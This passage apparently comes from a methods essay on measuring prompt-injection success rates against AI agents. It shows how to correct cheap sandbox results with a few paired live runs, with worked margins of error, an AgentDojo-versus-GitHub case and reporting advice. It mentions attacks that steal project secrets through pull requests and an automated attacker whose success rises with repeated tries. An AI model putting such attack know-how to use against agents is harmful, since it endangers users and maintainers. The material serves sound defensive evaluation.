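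More encouragingly, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated success at picking up objects and the results of 752 real tests. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that the correlation with real results was −0.475 for a general-purpose benchmark and 0.895 for a simulation built to match the real experiment. This favours copying the deployment a tester cares about over building one sandbox for every purpose.

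Sandbox results can correlate strongly with live results and still give the wrong rates. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot simulator, based on Google's video model Veo, whose results had a correlation of 0.86 with real ones but underestimated how often the robot succeeded. To estimate a live rate, testers have to measure this kind of error and correct for it.

### Correcting the rate with a few live runs

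*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to combine many automated predictions with a few reliable measurements. One example estimates the share of galaxies with spiral arms. A program can classify over a million images but makes mistakes, while people are more reliable but much slower. The method uses the program's answers for all the images, then adjusts the result by the program's average error on the images people also classified. To show that more than 20% of galaxies are spirals, the method needed 189 images classified by people, compared with 449 without the program.

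For a web agent, the sandbox result is the prediction and the live result is the reliable measurement. The tester runs many cases in the sandbox and a few in both settings:

estimated live rate = sandbox rate in the large set + (live rate − sandbox rate) in the paired cases

Suppose 12% of attacks succeed in 2,000 sandbox cases. The tester then runs another 100 cases in both settings, where 11 attacks succeed in the sandbox and 17 succeed live. The estimated live rate is 12% + (17% − 11%) = 18%.

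The estimate is one percentage point higher than the 17% from the live runs alone because the 100 paired cases were slightly harder for the attacker than usual. In the sandbox, attacks succeeded in 11% of the paired cases, compared with 12% of the large set.

The margin of error depends on how often the two settings disagree about individual cases. Each pair has a difference of +1 if the attack succeeds only live, −1 if it succeeds only in the sandbox, and 0 if the outcomes match. The 95% margin is:

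1.96 × √(variance of the paired differences ÷ n + variance of the sandbox outcomes ÷ N)

n is the number of pairs and N is the size of the large sandbox set. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is p × (1 − p), so the sandbox variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106. The variance of the paired differences is the share of pairs that disagree, minus the square of the average difference. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed only live and 4 only in the sandbox, this variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. If the numbers are 7 and 1, it is 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.076.

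| | 10 live-only, 4 sandbox-only | 7 live-only, 1 sandbox-only |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in both settings | 7 | 10 |
| Failed in both settings | 79 | 82 |
| Estimated live rate | 18% | 18% |
| 95% margin with the sandbox | 7.4 points | 5.6 points |
| 95% margin from the 100 live runs alone | 7.4 points | 7.4 points |

The 2,000 sandbox cases add nothing to the estimate's precision if there are 14 disagreements, but with 8 they make the estimate about as precise as one from 173 live runs.

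### When the correction helps

The corrected estimate is more precise than the live runs alone only if its variance is smaller:

Var(difference) ÷ n + Var(sandbox) ÷ N < Var(live) ÷ n

Multiplying both sides by n gives:

Var(difference) + (n ÷ N) × Var(sandbox) < Var(live)

The paired differences must therefore vary less than the live outcomes, by enough to offset the sandbox's sampling error. In the example, the variance of the live outcomes is 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. With 14 disagreements, the left side is 0.136 + 0.05 × 0.106, or just under 0.142, so the method narrowly fails to help. With 8 disagreements, the left side is 0.082, so the method helps.

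More sandbox runs shrink only the second term. If attacks succeed equally often in both settings and the number of sandbox runs is unlimited, the condition reduces to a case-by-case correlation above 0.5. This correlation differs from the SRCC, which compares whole agents, so a sandbox can rank agents correctly and still predict poorly which attacks work on any one of them.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a robot arm that picked up toy objects. They used 60 paired trials at a time and hundreds of extra simulated ones. The method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by over 25% when the case-by-case correlation was 0.72, and by over 20% when it was 0.59. When the correlation was about −0.05, the method saved no real trials, however many simulations they added.

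They also reduced random disagreement between the two settings by running 20 simulations from slightly different positions for each real starting position and averaging the scores. Testers of web agents could likewise run each paired case many times in the sandbox and use the attack's success rate.

The formula for the margin is unreliable when successes are rare, as they now are for the strongest agents. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed in the sandbox and all 100 pairs agree. The variance of the differences is zero, so the formula gives a margin of 0.4 points. But even if 2% of attacks succeeded only on the live system, 100 pairs would include no such case about 13% of the time. Badithela and colleagues used intervals that remain valid for small samples, which are wider but avoid this false precision.

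### AgentDojo on GitHub fails the condition

Isbarov and colleagues ran the same attacks in AgentDojo and on live GitHub workflows, so their results can be put into the formula. The outcomes differed in 18 of 69 cases, with 10 attacks succeeding only live and 8 only in AgentDojo. The variance of the differences is 18/69 − (2/69)² = 0.260, which is larger than the variance of the live outcomes, 0.162.

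The correction would therefore make the estimate less precise. The 69 live runs alone give a margin of about 9.5 points. With an unlimited number of AgentDojo runs, the corrected margin would be 12.0 points, about the same as discarding 26 of the live runs. Both margins are too narrow because the 69 cases come from only ten tasks, but this doesn't make the correction worthwhile. AgentDojo's overall rate was already close to the live one, so there was little average error to correct, and its errors on individual cases only added noise.

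Using InjecAgent and ToolEmu would not make the estimate worse. They scored every attack as a failure, so their sandbox rate is always zero and the corrected estimate equals the live rate.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed a tuned version that gives a poor predictor less weight:

estimated live rate = live rate in the pairs + λ × (sandbox rate in the large set − sandbox rate in the pairs)

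Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the sandbox. The best value depends on how closely sandbox and live outcomes are correlated, which the tester estimates from the pairs. In the invented example with 14 disagreements, λ is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 17% + 0.5 × (12% − 11%) = 17.5%, with a margin of about 6.7 points, so tuning λ makes a previously useless sandbox somewhat useful.

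For AgentDojo, λ is about 0.16, which would reduce the variance by about 2% at best, and even that gain isn't certain. The *PPI++* paper describes tuning λ as essentially never worse than using the reliable data alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this holds only for large samples, because λ is itself estimated with error.

Mani and colleagues calculate that, for data that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 69 pairs, this threshold is 0.12, or 0.18 if the tester estimates λ on one half of the pairs and applies it to the other to avoid margins of error that are too narrow. AgentDojo's correlation of 0.15 falls between the two. Attack outcomes are yes or no, so the thresholds are only a rough guide here, but the possible loss is small. If the sandbox results were unrelated to the live ones, the split version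 would increase the variance by about 3%, compared with 61% for the full correction on the GitHub data.

### What limits the number of live runs

Live runs still take the most effort, even with a good sandbox. In the example with 8 disagreements, reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 420 pairs with the sandbox and about 600 live runs without it.

Some live tests can't be run at all because they could harm third parties. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a similar problem with robots. In one simulated scene, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. The researchers recreated such scenes with props, but note that staged tests can't be fully realistic or cover every danger.

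Testers can avoid much of this harm by owning every account involved, as Isbarov and colleagues did with their disposable projects. The corrected figure is then an estimate of vulnerability in live execution, but not on the live web with its real users and attackers.

Asking for consent can change a live test's result as well as limit its sample. A site owner who agrees to a test might exempt the test accounts from the usual filters or watch them more closely. The people whose messages an agent reads would have to agree too, and those who do may not have typical inboxes. Many sites' terms forbid fake accounts or automated access, so live tests tend to take place on the platforms that allow them.

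These limits matter because the method assumes the paired cases are a random sample of all the cases. Suppose a fifth of the sandbox cases are too dangerous to run live, and the estimated live rate for the rest is 18%. The live rate for the dangerous fifth could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 14% to 34%. The tester should report the 18% only for the cases that were safe to run. If the target setting has a different mix of cases, the tester also has to reweight them with the transport formula.

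**Changes between runs** can look like differences between the sandbox and the live site. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses simulated sites partly because product listings and review counts on real sites change often. Testers can reduce the problem by running both halves of each pair close together and choosing at random which goes first. If the developer updates the agent halfway through, the earlier pairs will have tested a different version. If that leaves only 50 usable pairs, the 5.6-point margin in the example would grow to about 7.8 points.

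Live failures can also be hard to interpret. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well shops work with agents, notes that a failure on a live site doesn't separate what the agent couldn't do from what the site didn't allow. An attack may fail because the agent ignored it, because a moderator deleted the post, or because the site blocked the agent as a bot. The live rate counts all three as failed attacks, but only the first is evidence of the agent's resistance.

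### What a test report should record

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own agent only if they know what the testers ran.

| Record | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and dates of the runs |
| Harness | Version, standing instructions, type of page input, memory kept between tasks |
| Permissions | Tools, logins and spending limits, and which actions need the user's approval |
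| Safeguards | Filters and confirmation steps, including any that the testers switched off |
| Attacker's tries | Number of tries per case, feedback after each one, and the full attack text |
| Scoring | What counts as success, who or what judged it, and which cases were left out |

Changing the harness can make a prediction less accurate even when the model stays the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict agents' full scores on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks. In the easiest condition, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores. With a new harness, they explained 65%, although they still ranked the agents well. These benchmarks measure ability rather than security, but the effect could easily be as large for attacks.

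Testers should report permissions just as precisely. Isbarov and colleagues used each company's standard GitHub workflow, except that they changed the trigger in Google's to give outsiders' pull requests access to the project's secrets. Because they reported this change, maintainers who kept the standard trigger can tell that the results for stealing secrets may not apply to their project.

The number of tries can matter more than the choice of model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested an automated attacker on simulated customer-management software. The attacker's success rate was about 37% on the first attempt, over 85% within three rounds of improvement and nearly 100% after ten. Any of these figures could be reported as "the" attack success rate. A fair comparison between a sandbox and a live system also requires giving the attacker the same number of tries in both.

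Scoring rules are worth checking by hand. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a review that found seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let agents pass without the ability being tested or gave credit for wrong answers.

Testers who run the same cases in both settings should publish how many attacks succeeded in both, only live, only in the sandbox, and in neither. Isbarov and colleagues did this, which made the AgentDojo calculation possible. In the invented example, readers could not tell from the totals alone, 11 successes in the sandbox and 17 live, whether the sandbox had improved the estimate.
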